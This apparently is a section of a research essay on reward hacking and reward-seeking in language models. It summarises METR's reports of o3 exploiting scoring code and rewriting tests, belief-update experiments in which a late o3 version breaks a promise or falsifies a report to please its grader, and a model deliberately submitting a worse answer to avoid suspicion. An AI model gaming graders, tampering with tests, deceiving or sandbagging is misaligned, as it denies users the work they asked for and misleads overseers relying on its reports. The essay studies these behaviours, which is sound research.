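In the experiment with the hand-designed reward, we can call the shortcut a failure by the reward alone, without appealing to any standard behind it. The agents learned a habit that brought reward quickly and never learned the policy that would have scored highest. Step 3 of the four-step argument, that the plan the evaluator scores highest can't be an error, therefore doesn't apply to the shortcut.

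### Knowing what the user wanted

In most AI training, a separate program or model scores the output of the model being trained. The model being trained doesn't automatically care about those scores, but it might come to care about them after enough training.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, described a series of exploits in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, but its program instead returned an answer that the scoring system had already worked out. An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks. On another collection, where it could read the whole scoring program, exploits were more than 43 times as common. On one task, it eventually exploited the scoring in every run.

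METR asked o3 whether one of these plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no ten times out of ten. These answers don't show that o3 disowned the exploit, because the question was about the user. Evaluation-child could truthfully say that his mother would be appalled by the scribbles, and go on scribbling. The answers do rule out the possibility that o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted. (On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user intended, so a misunderstanding is possible there.) METR also notes that models claim they would never do such things, which is closer to disowning an exploit, but their behavior contradicts the claim.

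METR then tested whether o3 would give up the exploit when told to. It added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 still chose an exploit in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have realized that the story was made up. METR also paid people to do its tasks, offering more money for higher scores, and knew of only one comparable exploit by them. Those people presumably cared about something besides the score, but they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

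So o3 did not give up a higher score to do what it knew the user wanted. This doesn't show that o3 valued the score. As METR points out, its tests gave o3 no reward for scoring well. The exploits were probably left over from training, where similar tricks had been rewarded. They could reflect a desire for high scores wherever they are available, or just a habit of taking shortcuts in code. METR's results are consistent with both explanations.

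Some of the models METR tested also changed the tests or the scoring code, always to get a higher score. These changes damaged the evaluator rather than repairing it. But they show only how the models treat a scoring program that someone else set up to judge them. The models might treat an evaluator they relied on for their own decisions quite differently.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

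If a model is trying to please its grader, its behavior should change when it starts to believe that the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

Telling the model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which shows how little a model's stated loyalties can prove. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that described what various parties wanted. The preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, and the documents never showed an AI model acting on them.

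The researchers also had to deal with a second ambiguity. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes double quotes and starts using them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users probably like double quotes too. In the latter case, the model is using the grader as an estimate of what users want. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of a model that the grader wanted double quotes and users wanted single ones, and taught another copy the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs written with double quotes, the result is

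*R*(grader wants double, users want single) − *R*(grader wants single, users want double).

A model that always follows the grader gets 1, one that always follows users gets −1, and one that ignores both gets 0. (For most comparisons, the researchers used a logarithmic version that works better when *R* is close to 0 or 1.)

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They think the training had not worked well on this model.

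They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, so none of them is the o3 that OpenAI released. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less across versions.

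#### A broken promise

In the most revealing test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
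|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually did what it believed the grader wanted, whether that meant keeping its promise or breaking it. When it thought the grader wanted honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, so finishing tasks wasn't its top priority. It had also learned that the grader and the leadership disagreed, so it wasn't just using the grader to estimate what the leadership wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

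In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, the late version recalled that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would fail it if it kept the promise, described what it was about to do as deception, and did it. Like o3 in METR's tests, it could identify whose standard it was violating and violated it anyway.

The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behavior. Nearly all of the difference came from the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets contained so much about honesty. That is a reason to trust the gap between the two columns more than the figures in either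 one.

Training a model to exploit its tests seems to make it more responsive to graders' preferences in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding problems until they learned to rewrite the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly a grader's supposed preference on a minor point of coding style affected each model. The average effect rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to rewrite them.

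The evidence that ordinary training has this effect comes from one run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result could be hard to interpret, because they had revised their own documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo may have no tendency to favor what graders reward, or it may not have learned the documents well enough for the test to reveal one. The evidence so far does not justify assuming that all such training produces models like the late version of o3.

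#### The last word or a means to something else

A model might seek its grader's approval to avoid being modified or to gain influence later, much as a student who thinks an exam is foolish may still learn what the examiners like because she wants the license. The grader's verdict would then neither estimate nor define what the model values. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both this sort of model and one that seeks approval for its own sake, since the two behave alike as long as the grader is present.

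Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the desire for reward as one of a family of motives that would all do equally well in training, with no special reason to expect it over the others. It is therefore risky to infer a model's values from its behavior in training.

It also affects how we should interpret a model's choice to accept a lower score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task, but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It accepted a lower score without rejecting the exploit, so anyone looking for the second sign would have to know why the model made that choice.

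One way to tell the motives apart would be to convince a model that the grader no longer has any power over it. A model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake would keep trying to get it, while one that wants approval only as a means to something else would stop.

Evidence from inside a model may also help. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. Such results bear directly on Turner's distinction between grader-optimizers and other agents, which is based on what they plan about. But an agent with any of these motives could think about the grader, and so could one that treats the grader as an estimate.

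### Why training might favor following the grader

Training can reinforce a habit regardless of the motive behind it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about how models acquire bad traits with quantities that researchers can compare and test.

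The earlier post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about reward. A made-up example shows why this could happen. Suppose that each time a habit is rewarded, the odds that the model will repeat it rise by 10%, and that training takes 1,000 steps spread evenly over 100 tasks. A trick that works on only one task would be rewarded at most 10 times, which would multiply its odds by about 2.6. A habit of working out what the grader will score highly might be rewarded on every task. Even if its odds started at a million to one against, 145 rewarded steps would make them even. If training used a single task, the trick would have as many chances to be rewarded as the general habit, without starting from such low odds.

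If following the grader spreads this way, we should judge the exploits differently by the standard of function. Rewards that depended on the grader's verdict reinforced whatever got a good verdict, just as the rewards for pictures of diamonds reinforced showing pictures. A model that satisfies its grader against the user's interests may then be working as training shaped it to, even though its designers wanted something else. But its training history doesn't determine whether the model would endorse the result.

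### Testing for repair

Repair would be the most informative of the three signs, and researchers could test for it by adapting the method of opposed beliefs. They could give a model a grading program that overrates one kind of bad answer, and let the model both use the program to choose among its own answers and edit it. One copy of the model would have learned that its trainers reward such edits, and another that they penalize them.

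A model that fixed the fault only when it expected a reward would be following its trainers. If it fixed the fault whether or not it expected a reward, even when doing so left it worse off, it would be treating the program's scores as estimates of something it cared about. If it changed the program to give higher scores in both cases, it would look like a grader-optimizer. A model that left the program alone would be harder to interpret, because it might be content with the scores or might not have noticed the fault. The researchers would first have to show it the bad answers and ask what it thought of them.
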